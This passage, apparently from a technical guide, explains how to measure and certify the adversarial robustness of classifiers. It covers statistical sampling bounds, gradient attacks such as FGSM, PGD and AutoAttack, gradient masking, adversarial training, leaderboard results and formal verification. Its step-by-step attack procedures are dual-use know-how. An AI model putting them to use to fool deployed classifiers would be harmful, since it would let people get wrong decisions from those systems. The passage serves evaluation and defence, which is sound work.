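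The company can still derive a threshold from the consequences of errors. Suppose it receives 20,000 complaints a year and expects 5,000 of them to be worded as unusually as the test versions. Each percentage point of accuracy lost on those complaints means 50 more wrong decisions a year, so a limit of five points would allow 250. If the company can show that its staff have time to find and correct that many, it can justify the limit with a reason that an outsider can question.

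The requirement should state a minimum accuracy on the altered cases as well as a limit on the drop. With only a five-point limit on the drop, a poor model that went from 80% to 78% would pass, while the language model would fail despite being 88% accurate after rewording.

Guidance also differs on when to set thresholds. AESIA asks providers to document minimum acceptable values for their robustness metrics, but it allows developers to settle on specific thresholds during development rather than in advance. If a system does badly, AESIA's six-step procedure allows the developer to revise the objectives, metrics or experiments and repeat the process until the system reaches its goal.

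Some repetition is normal, since developers improve models by testing them. But if the developer also changes the metric or drops a difficult perturbation, the model may finally pass only because the test became easier. Repeated tests on the same altered complaints also bias the results, as they do with ordinary test sets. The rule in the draft standard gives better protection, especially if the company keeps one set of altered complaints for a single final test.

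### Estimating rare failures

Ten rewordings per complaint are too few to measure a failure that occurs once in a thousand times. If a model fails at a rate p and the samples are independent, the probability of seeing no failure in n samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*. If a model gets all 3,000 sampled versions right, its failure rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, because a model with a 0.1% failure rate would get them all right only about 5% of the time. If the model gets one wrong, the same bound requires about 4,750 samples. PRBench, the benchmark described earlier, tests 100 random changes per image, which can at best show that the failure rate for a given image is below about 3%.

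The rule covers only what the developer sampled. If the company tested 3,000 versions of one complaint, the result applies only to that complaint. Testing three versions of each of the 1,000 complaints would not give 3,000 independent samples, because a model that fails on one version of a complaint is more likely to fail on the others. To make a claim about complaints in general, the company would need to test one version of each of 3,000 different complaints.

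Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, extend this reasoning to cases with some failures and then combine the results from many inputs. For each input, they test whether the share of failing perturbations is at most a chosen limit κ. If k of n samples fail, they calculate the probability of seeing k or fewer failures when the true rate is exactly κ:

p-value = Σ C(n, i) κⁱ (1 − κ)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k

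where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of n. The input passes if this value is no greater than a chosen error level α. With no failures, the sum reduces to (1 − κ)ⁿ, the expression behind the rule of three. Two failures in 30 samples give a p-value of 0.9967 for a limit of 1%, so they provide no evidence at all that the true rate is below the limit.

If P is the share of inputs that pass, Mu and Lim prove that accuracy on randomly perturbed inputs is higher than

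(1 − κ)(P − α)/(1 + α)

Subtracting α allows for inputs that passed by luck, and multiplying by 1 − κ allows for the failures that a passing input may still have. If 95% of inputs passed, the guarantee would be only 69.5% with κ and α both set to 10%, but 92.1% with both set to 1%. A developer therefore gains nothing by choosing lenient settings, which is an advantage over measures that report only the share of inputs that pass.

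Mu and Lim applied the method to CIFAR-10 photographs with the usual radius of 8/255. A network whose training method aims to balance average and worst-case performance had the best guarantee, just over 90.6%. A network trained on images altered by an attack came second, at slightly above 80%.

The method needs many samples for each input. With κ and α at 1%, an input passes only if none of 459 perturbations causes a failure. A computer can easily generate that many noisy versions of an image, but the company's staff could hardly write 459 faithful rewordings of every complaint. If the company only wants the average accuracy on reworded complaints, it can estimate that directly from far fewer versions, with a clustered standard error.

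Plain sampling becomes impractical when failures are extremely rare. If one sample in a billion fails, a developer would need about three billion samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) adapts a technique from physics and statistics called *multi-level splitting*, which reaches a rare event through a chain of more common ones.

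The method needs a score that shows how close the model is to failing. For a classifier, this can be the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class, so that the model fails once the result reaches zero. The procedure then works as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 random perturbations and calculate the score for each.
2. Keep the 10% that come closest to failure, and use the lowest score among them as the new minimum.
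3. Copy the kept perturbations until there are 10,000 again.
4. Move each copy in a series of small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the perturbation set or falls below the minimum score.
5. Repeat from step 2 until at least 10% of the perturbations make the model fail.

Multiplying the shares from all the rounds gives the estimated failure probability. If each of six rounds kept 10% of the perturbations, and 40% of those remaining after the last round caused failures, the estimate would be 0.1⁶ × 0.4, or four in ten million. Since some models may never fail, Webb and colleagues added a rule that ends the search once the estimate falls below a chosen minimum.

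They tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Other researchers had specified 500 properties for this network, of which 172 could be violated. Splitting found a violation for all 172. Plain sampling missed eight of them, even with ten billion samples per property, and took about three minutes per run, compared with three seconds for splitting. For the more common violations, the two methods gave matching estimates.

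Splitting also worked on an image network with about two million parameters, but whether it is practical depends on how much time or money each run of the model takes. With 10,000 perturbations and 1,000 small steps for each, as in the collision experiment, a single round takes ten million runs. A company that paid for every call to a language model could not afford this. Splitting also requires a score and a way to make small random steps. Both are simple for pixel values, but moving gradually from one faithful rewording to another is harder.

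A low failure rate applies only to the perturbations and radius used to estimate it. Webb and colleagues showed this with a network for handwritten digits that they trained to withstand changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. During training, the network also became more robust to changes of up to 0.2, but its robustness to changes of up to 0.3 began to fall after about 20 passes through the training data.

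Sampling cannot rule out a failure, even within the tested radius. The draft standard calls statistical methods "not sound", meaning they can produce counterexamples but cannot guarantee that none exist. Webb and colleagues accept that their method may be unsuitable when someone is trying to cause an error, because random draws can miss weaknesses that a targeted search would find.

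## Searching for the most damaging perturbation

Random samples rarely contain the change that does the most harm, so an evaluator who expects deliberate interference has to search for it. For a test set of n cases, robust accuracy is

robust accuracy = (1/n) Σ 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ in S]

where S is the perturbation set, xᵢ is the i-th input, yᵢ is its correct answer, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not.

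An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because it may miss a harmful δ. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof. If an attack turned 300 of the invented complaint classifier's 940 correct answers into errors, the classifier's robust accuracy would be at most 64%. A second attack that did the same to another 50 would lower the bound to 59%.

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) express the same quantity in terms of distances. For each input, they search for the smallest change that causes an error, then count the inputs for which that change is larger than ε. One search per input gives an estimate for every ε.

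### A thousand small changes in the same direction

A linear model shows why random testing misses the worst case. Suppose a model multiplies each of 1,000 features by a weight of +0.02 or −0.02 and adds up the products to get a score. A positive score means "genuine", and one genuine complaint scores 0.8. Each feature may change by up to ε = 0.05.

Changing one feature by 0.05 shifts the score by only 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. But an attacker can lower every feature with a positive weight and raise every feature with a negative weight. Each change then lowers the score, and together they lower it by 1.0, to −0.2, which flips the output.

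If a tester instead shifts each feature up or down at random, most of the shifts cancel out, and their sum has a standard deviation of 0.001 × √1,000, or about 0.03. At least 900 of the 1,000 shifts would have to be in the harmful direction to use up the margin of 0.8. The probability of that is below 1 in 10¹³⁸, so no realistic number of random tests would find the failure.

The difference grows with the number of features. With 4,000 features, the chosen change would shift the score four times as far, but a random change would typically shift it only twice as far.

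### Following the gradient

In the linear model, the attacker can read the worst direction off the weights. In a neural network, the gradient provides this information, but only for the immediate surroundings of the input. The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues used on the panda photograph, calculates the gradient once and moves every input value by the full radius:

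x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

Here L is the *loss*, a measure of the model's error, and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only the direction, up or down, for each input value. For a linear model, this gives exactly the most damaging perturbation. In a neural network, the gradient changes as the input changes, so the direction that seems best at the original input may be a poor one halfway through the perturbation.

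*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, gives the update rule:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α × sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y)))

The step size is α, and Π is the *projection*, which returns any value that has moved too far to the edge of the allowed range. A full attack works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the radius.
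2. Calculate the gradient and move every value up or down by α.
3. Apply the projection, and keep every pixel within its legal range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times. Durgule used 20 steps, each a quarter of ε.
5. Start again from other random points, and count the case as a failure if any run causes an error.

Suppose a pixel has the value 100 on the scale from 0 to 255, with ε = 8 and α = 2. If the random start is 103 and the gradient keeps pointing up, the pixel moves to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection reduces to 108. It stays there until the gradient changes direction.

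### Four attacks in sequence

With PGD, the evaluator has to choose a step size, a number of steps and a loss, and a poor choice makes the attack weak. Croce and Hein designed *AutoAttack* in 2020 to remove these choices. It runs four attacks in a fixed order. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. The third searches for the smallest harmful change. The fourth, Square Attack, changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to an error.

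Each attack runs only on the cases that the previous ones failed to break. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues demonstrate this with the first two attacks on 50 photographs in *RobustBench*, the software behind a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers. The network classified 46 of the photographs correctly before the attacks. The first attack broke 19 of these, and the second broke one of the remaining 27, which left 26 of the 50 (52%) correctly classified. An ordinary PGD attack had left 58%.

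The choice of attack can also change which model looks best. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared a ResNet-18 they had trained on attacked CIFAR-10 photographs with versions containing an extra module, including their own, A3, and an older one, CAS. The radius was 8/255.

| Accuracy | ResNet-18 | With CAS | With A3 |
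|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 85.04% | 82.45% | 84.37% |
| FGSM | 56.96% | 56.81% | 62.43% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 49.12% | 50.02% | 58.66% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 47.51% | 48.93% | 57.01% |
| AutoAttack | 44.28% | 43.40% | 47.28% |

An evaluator who used only FGSM would overstate the plain network's robust accuracy by at least 12.7 points. CAS appears to help under PGD but slightly lowers robust accuracy under AutoAttack. A3 helps against every attack and slightly lowers accuracy on unaltered images, but its lead shrinks from 9.5 points under 20-step PGD to 3.0 under AutoAttack.

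Square Attack needs only the model's output scores, so it also works on a model that the evaluator can access only over the internet. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) use an evolutionary search that also needs only scores. Each round scores 22 new candidate images and shifts the next round towards the better ones, so a single search of up to 500 rounds can require scores for 11,000 images. Someone rewording a false complaint would usually see only the final verdict, which gives even less guidance than scores, so a limit on repeat submissions would be a real obstacle.

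AutoAttack does not measure how far its result lies above the true robust accuracy. To get closer, Scionis and colleagues selected combinations from a larger pool of attacks. Under the Euclidean distance rule, a combination limited to 4,000 passes through the model did at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 of 13 networks, although AutoAttack used up to 7,566 passes. Under the rule that limits each pixel separately, their combinations did at least as well on 10.

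### When the gradient is hidden

A developer can make an attack fail without making the model more robust. Suppose the developer of the linear model rounds every feature to the nearest 0.1 before multiplying it by its weight. A small enough change in a feature now almost never alters the score, so the gradient is zero. FGSM then has no direction in which to change the input, so the measured robust accuracy equals the clean accuracy.

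The weakness remains after rounding. If the feature values are spread evenly, a harmful change of 0.05 pushes about half of them across a rounding boundary, and each of those moves by a full 0.1, so the score still falls by about 1.0. An attacker can find this change just by calculating the gradient as if the rounding did not exist. Researchers call this problem *gradient masking*.

In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partially. Researchers then put more emphasis on *adaptive attacks*, which an evaluator designs for a particular defence. But in 2020, Tramèr and colleagues got past thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. A developer who wants a defence to work may not search hard for an attack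 that defeats it, which is a good reason to have someone else do the search.

AutoAttack has not solved the problem entirely. The leaderboard of RobustBench also records results from other attacks, and some are much lower:

- One network keeps only the strongest signals in each layer. AutoAttack gave it 18.50%, but an evaluation that restarted Square Attack 30 times reduced this to 7.40%.
- A network based on differential equations scored 71.28% under AutoAttack. Adding perturbations that evaluators had calculated on a different robust network lowered the figure to 64.20%.
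- MeanSparse, a technique that blocks small variations in a network's internal signals, reached 75.28%. Its figure fell to 73.10% when the attack used a smooth approximation of the blocking step, and the network lost first place.

To limit such cases, Croce and colleagues generally accept only networks that have usable gradients, involve no randomness and do not run an optimisation procedure for each input. A company's own system may break all three rules, so its evaluator should check the attack as well as the model:

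- Add steps and restarts until the measured accuracy stops falling.
- Compare PGD with weaker methods. If random changes or FGSM cause more errors than PGD, something is wrong with the attack.
- Run a search that uses no gradients, and be suspicious if it succeeds where PGD fails.
- Try perturbations made for a similar model.
- Increase the radius until the attacker could replace the whole image. Accuracy should fall to zero, and if it doesn't, the attack is faulty.
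- Attack the complete system, including any rounding or filtering of inputs, and adapt the attack to any unusual component.

### What an attack's path reveals

Durgule recorded every step of PGD attacks on three small networks that classify pictures of clothing, whereas most evaluations record only whether an attack succeeded. One network was trained normally, and the other two were trained on a mix of unaltered images and images attacked within a radius of 0.1 or 0.2.

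| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Attacked within 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Attacked within 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Durgule found that the loss rose similarly for the two robust networks, to 0.388 and 0.440, although their robust accuracies at a radius of 0.2 differ by 60 points. Durgule concluded that a smooth, slow rise in the loss does not measure robustness. However, the recorded attacks used a radius of 0.1, at which the two robust accuracies differ by only 2.3 points, so similar losses are unsurprising.

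The result for gradients is more convincing. At the first step, the average similarity between successive gradients (where 1 means the same direction) was 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. Yet the network trained at 0.2 was more robust at both radii, so an evaluator who took steady gradients as a sign of robustness would have chosen the less robust network.

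The study also recorded the step at which each answer first became wrong. The ordinary network mostly failed at the first step. If this record shows that many cases first fail near the end of an attack, the evaluator should add more steps.

The network trained at a radius of 0.1 lost almost all its robustness when the attack's radius doubled, so a robustness figure is of little use to buyers without the attack radius used to measure it.

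### The leaderboard in spring 2026

RobustBench lists clean accuracy next to the lowest robust accuracy from any accepted evaluation. The CIFAR-10 figures below date from 2 April 2026 and the ImageNet figures from 22 May 2026. The ImageNet perturbation radius is 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 radius.

| | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 94.78% | 0.00% | 76.52% | 0.00% |
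| Most robust entry | 93.68% | 73.71% | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| Robust entry with the highest clean accuracy | 95.23% | 68.06% | 81.48% | 58.50% |

Even the best networks misclassify roughly a quarter of the small photographs and two fifths of the larger ones after changes that people hardly notice. They seem to lose little or no accuracy on unaltered images because the comparison is uneven. The ordinary ImageNet network is a ResNet-50, while the most robust entry is a much larger and newer design.

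The leaderboard also omits the network from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025). Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust, both higher than the most robust listed entry's.

Rankings also depend heavily on the radius. When Scionis and colleagues varied it, 17 CIFAR-10 networks moved at least five places in the ranking under the Euclidean rule, and all ten ImageNet networks moved at least two under the pixel rule. They therefore recommend plotting robust accuracy against the radius. A buyer whose cameras or users produce changes larger or smaller than 8/255 should ask for this plot.

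### Training on attacked inputs

Nearly all the leading entries rely on *adversarial training*, in which the developer trains the model on the worst changes that an attack can find. Gonçalves and colleagues write the aim as

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [maximum over δ in S of L(f(x + δ), y)]

where θ stands for the model's parameters. For each batch of training images, the developer first runs an attack such as PGD to approximate the maximum, then adjusts θ to reduce the loss on the attacked images. With ten attack steps, each update takes about eleven gradient calculations instead of one. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) names this computing cost as an obstacle to training larger models.

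Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs, by eleven points for the ResNet-18 in the PRBench experiment described earlier. In 2019, Tsipras and colleagues argued that the conflict between accuracy and robustness can be a property of the task itself. In the linear example, suppose each of the 1,000 features leans slightly towards the correct class, by 0.04 on average. Together they produce the score of 0.8 and are almost always right. Suppose one more feature is right 95% of the time and no allowed change can affect it. Ordinary training would rely on the 1,000 weak features because together they are more accurate. But a change of 0.05 reverses the average lean of each one, so a robust model has to ignore them and cannot do better than 95%.

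Accuracy and robustness need not conflict in real tasks. If inputs with different correct answers always lie more than 2ε apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust to every perturbation of size up to ε. Such separation is plausible for photographs when ε is small, since people label the original and the attacked version the same way. The difficulty would then be finding such a classifier with limited data.

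In 2022, Pang and colleagues argued that the problem lies in the usual definition of robustness, because it encourages a model to give the same output throughout the radius even where the true class probabilities vary. They trained a network to match those probabilities instead. On RobustBench, it has 89.01% clean and 63.35% robust accuracy. Another network with the same architecture and number of extra training images has 88.54% and 64.20%, so the new definition did not clearly improve both.

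More data and larger networks have helped more. A 2018 network that established PGD training has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The leading entry, from 2024, used 300 million artificial images and reached 93.68% and 73.71%. Wu and colleagues compared training with and without such images. Their network reached 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% under a 40-step PGD attack when trained only on the original photographs, and 94.40% and 73.77% when 90% of the training images were artificial. A shortage of data had caused much of the loss in accuracy, at least for this type of network.

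These improvements may have a limit at the usual radius of 8/255. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) summarises the 2024 scaling study as predicting that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, partly because some attacked images also fool people. A few of the changes allowed at that radius would then alter what the picture shows.

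Zimmerli and colleagues also tested 36 existing models with visible changes such as coloured masks and artistic styles. The share of right answers that turned wrong fell by about 3 percentage points with ten times as much training data and by about 13 with a network ten times as large. Larger networks were usually trained on more data, so the two effects are hard to separate.

### The accuracy cost in VanillaBench

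A paper on a new robust network normally reports the network's clean accuracy, but often omits the clean accuracy of the same design after ordinary training. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (July 2026) collected the missing figures for 186 RobustBench entries. The study compared each entry's clean accuracy with several published results for ordinary networks, including the best on record for the same dataset and one for the same or a closely related architecture. It did not train any networks.

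| Dataset and distance rule | Robust networks | Average clean accuracy | Gap to best ordinary network | Gap to matched architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pixel rule | 98 | 87.49% | 12.0 points | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean rule | 20 | 91.79% | 7.7 points | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, pixel rule | 38 | 66.61% | 29.5 points | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, pixel rule | 30 | 73.12% | 17.9 points | 8.5 points |

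The gap to the best ordinary network overstates the accuracy lost to robustness, because that network may be much larger or trained on far more data. The matched comparison is fairer, but for 94 networks Bunzel found no published result for the exact architecture and used a related one. Counting only exact matches reduces the CIFAR-100 gap from 17.5 to 14.0 points, though only ten networks remain.

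The ImageNet figure is the most reliable, since all 30 matches are exact and 29 of the robust networks used no extra training data. It could still be too low for a developer starting today, because Bunzel took the results for ordinary networks from older training recipes, and newer recipes give better accuracy.

These averages also include networks from as far back as 2018. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet networks rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024. Two of the 186 networks were about 0.4 points more accurate than their matched ordinary versions. A drop of 8.5 points in accuracy is therefore typical of past work, and a developer with enough data and computing power may see a smaller drop.

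### When nobody is attacking

Researchers disagree about whether worst-case perturbations matter for a system that nobody has a reason to attack. Camera noise and typing errors do not follow the gradient, and the linear example shows how unlikely they are to match the worst direction by chance. But the accuracy lost on unperturbed inputs when a model is made robust affects all ordinary use.

Zhang and colleagues' two ResNet-18s allow a rough calculation. The adversarially trained one is 11.02 points less accurate on unaltered images but 46.34 points more accurate under attack. If a share q of all inputs came from a successful worst-case search, the robust network would make fewer errors only if

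46.34 × q > 11.02 × (1 − q)

which requires q to be above 19%. For the most robust CIFAR-10 entry and the ordinary network on RobustBench, which differ by only 1.1 points in clean accuracy, the break-even share is about 1.5%. The calculation treats all errors as equally costly, and one successful attack on a bank may cost more than a thousand ordinary mistakes.

Adversarial training is also an unreliable protection against natural changes such as fog, so a developer who is worried about them should test for them directly. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on pictures with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while the three adversarially trained ones classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. They report that adversarial training does improve average accuracy across all the types of corruption in the collection the foggy pictures came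 from. On ImageNet, however, their tables include an adversarially trained network with an average accuracy of 36.09% on corrupted images, compared with 39.48% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

Defenders of worst-case testing also argue that robust networks have other advantages. RobustBench lists research in which networks robust to small changes were easier to interpret or adapted better to new tasks. Some researchers also hope that such networks see more as people do. Reznik and colleagues tested this with 1,008 computer-generated images on which pairs of robust networks disagreed. They asked 60 people to choose between the two networks' labels. Each of the four networks matched people's choices about half the time, largely because only one network in each pair could match the person's choice. A more informative result is that 17 other robust networks agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while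 people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time, so robustness within a small radius had not made these networks categorize images as people do.

The more practical objection is that developers often cannot rule out an attack. Customers, for example, have no reason to study a complaint classifier until it starts refusing refunds. Running an attack also takes much less compute than adversarial training, and the developer does not have to retrain the model if the result is bad. A company whose classifier had near-zero robust accuracy could keep the more accurate model, limit repeat submissions and have staff check the largest refunds.

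## Proving that no allowed perturbation changes the output

A proof that gives a lower bound on robust accuracy must cover every allowed perturbation, including those nobody has tried. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test cases that the model gets right and for which such a proof exists.

In the invented example, the attacks left 590 of the 1,000 complaints correctly classified. Suppose a developer can prove that 520 of those 590 stay correct under every allowed change. Robust accuracy on the 1,000 complaints is then between 52% and 59%. The other 70 are undecided, since no attack has caused them to be misclassified and no proof covers them. A better attack or proof would narrow the range.

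A *verifier* is a program that searches for such proofs. It is *sound* if everything it proves is true. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. A sound but incomplete verifier may fail to prove that a stable case is stable, so the certified accuracy can be too low but is still a valid lower bound.

For a linear model, the proof takes one division. The earlier example had 1,000 features, weights of +0.02 or −0.02 and a score of 0.8. If each feature may change by up to ε, the score can fall by at most 1,000 × 0.02 × ε, or 20ε. The output therefore cannot change for any ε below 0.8/20 = 0.04. Being able to calculate this limit exactly is an advantage of logistic regression for a developer who has to prove stability, although the result may only confirm that the model is fragile.

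### Interval bounds by hand

Neural networks are harder because of the cut-offs between layers. The most common cut-off is relu(z), which equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a tiny network with two inputs and two hidden units:

h₁ = relu(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = relu(x₁ + x₂)

score = 2h₁ − h₂ + 0.6

A positive score means "genuine". For the input (0.5, 0.2), h₁ is 0.3, h₂ is 0.7 and the score is 0.5. Each coordinate may change by up to ε = 0.1.

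*Interval bound propagation* sends ranges through the network instead of single numbers:

1. x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3.
2. x₁ − x₂ therefore lies between 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. This range is positive, so h₁ has the same range.
3. x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and so does h₂.
4. The lowest possible score combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂: 2 × 0.1 − 0.9 + 0.6 = −0.1.

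Because −0.1 is negative, the method gives no certificate, even though the output is stable. Both sums stay positive throughout the allowed range, so the cut-offs never take effect and the score simplifies to x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.6. Its true minimum is +0.1, at x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.3.

The intervals were too pessimistic because they treated h₁ and h₂ as independent. The lowest h₁ requires x₁ = 0.4, while the highest h₂ requires x₁ = 0.6, and no input can satisfy both. In a deep network, this kind of error grows from layer to layer. However, the method takes only about as much compute as running the network twice.

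### Linear bounds and branch-and-bound

The CROWN family of verifiers avoids much of this error by expressing each hidden unit as a formula in the inputs, so that x₁ can cancel out as it does above. On the tiny network, this gives the exact minimum of +0.1.

The proof is harder when a unit's sum z can be either positive or negative, because ReLU then bends within the range of possible sums. The verifier replaces ReLU over that range with two straight lines, a lower bound and an upper bound. The lower bound can be az for any slope a between 0 and 1.

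Whether the proof succeeds can depend on the slope. Suppose the constant in the score is 0.9 instead of 0.6 and the radius is 0.2, so that x₁ − x₂ runs from −0.1 to 0.7. A slope of 0 gives a lower bound on the score of −0.2, and a slope of 1 gives exactly 0, so neither proves stability. With a slope of 0.5, x₁ cancels out and the score is at least 0.9 − 2x₂. Since x₂ is at most 0.4, the score is at least 0.1, which proves stability. The verifier α-CROWN uses gradients to search for good slopes.

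If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier can split the problem into smaller ones. This is *branch-and-bound*. On the original tiny network, even plain intervals succeed once the range of x₁ is in three pieces:

| Range of x₁ | Lowest h₁ | Highest h₂ | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 to 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 0.45 to 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

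Every piece has a positive lowest score, so together they prove that no allowed change flips the output.

Splitting the inputs is practical for two numbers but not for the 3,072 in a small photograph, so verifiers for image networks usually split on hidden units. They treat the cases where a unit's sum is positive and where it is negative separately, because relu is a straight line in each. With 30 undecided units there could be over a billion combinations, although good bounds usually settle most of them early. A complete verifier is guaranteed to give an answer eventually, but it may take far too long.

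### The 2026 verification contest

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual contest, VNN-COMP, since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the latest one in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main track had 3,373 problems, each with a network, a property to prove or disprove and a time limit. The limit was, for example, 20 seconds for small text classifiers, 100 seconds for several sets of image networks and 480 seconds for traffic-sign networks. The organisers ran every tool on rented machines of equal cost, and the leading tools used a machine with a single graphics processor.

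The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound. It solved 3,164 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. A deliberately simple tool, which runs a PGD attack and then tries linear bounds without splitting, solved 46%.

The overall figure hides large differences between the sets of problems:

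| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |
| Image networks for 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| VGG16, a large image network | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

A problem's difficulty depends on more than the number of parameters. VGG16 is about 1,800 times as large as the biggest of the transformers, but some of its 18 problems allow changes to only a single pixel. The collision-avoidance networks have only five inputs, yet when researchers first tried to verify them, the problems took between seconds and days, and some never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

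These percentages do not measure the share of ordinary test images that a verifier could decide. The transformer problems exclude images that a simple method could already certify and images on which an attack succeeded. The problems for the 100-class networks also exclude the easy proofs but include some images with known counterexamples.

One result from the transformer problems needs independent checking. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, returned proofs for all 200 problems, while the next best tool, α,β-CROWN, returned 123. This might be a real advance, but the organisers accept a proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample, and hardly any of these problems had one that was easy to find. Elsewhere in the contest, ACT gave ten answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

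### Certified accuracy next to clean accuracy

Networks are easier to verify if their developers train them for it. *Certified training* includes the bounds in the training objective, so that the network learns to keep its worst-case score on the correct side of the decision threshold. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes theoretical results that support this idea. For any network, there is a similar one whose robustness can be proved with plain intervals, but it would probably have to be exponentially large.

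Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image networks in this way for a new set of contest problems and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The results show roughly what current methods achieve. TinyImageNet is a collection of photographs in 200 classes.

| Images and radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
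|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

At the usual radius of 8/255, the better of the two CIFAR-10 networks has a certified accuracy of about 35%, and it misclassifies more than two fifths of the unaltered images. The leading RobustBench entry has 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images and 73.71% under attack, but the second figure was measured against known attacks and is not proven. A buyer currently has to choose between proofs and much higher accuracy. The more accurate network will usually be the better choice, unless deliberate interference would be extremely damaging.

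Undecided cases can also affect a comparison between models. At a radius of 2/255, the standard network has higher certified accuracy than the wide network. But if every undecided image were stable, the standard network's robust accuracy would be 72.62% and the wide network's would be 74.61%. The wide network may therefore be more robust but harder to verify. A provider that reports certified accuracy should state the share of undecided cases alongside it.

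Those cases also use most of the computing time. The six networks had 2,994 of them, and at 1,000 seconds each, the verifier ran for the equivalent of almost five weeks on one machine without getting an answer. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes memory as another constraint, because standard implementations have to hold all the weights and bound calculations on one processor. The paper adapts techniques from the training of large models to spread this data over several processors.

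### Randomized smoothing

Another approach, from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), builds a new classifier from any existing one without examining the network's internals. The developer makes many copies of the input, adds random noise drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, and runs the original classifier on all of them. The new classifier outputs the most common answer.

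If the original classifier gives the winning answer on a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is above one half, then no change with a Euclidean size below

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result of the vote. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it.

The formula comes from the classifier that is easiest to fool. Cohen and colleagues proved that, among all classifiers that put a share p of the noisy copies on the correct side, this is one with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. That boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) away from the input. If the attacker moves the input by less than this distance, more than half of the copies stay on the correct side and the vote does not change. The same guarantee therefore holds for every other classifier with the same p.

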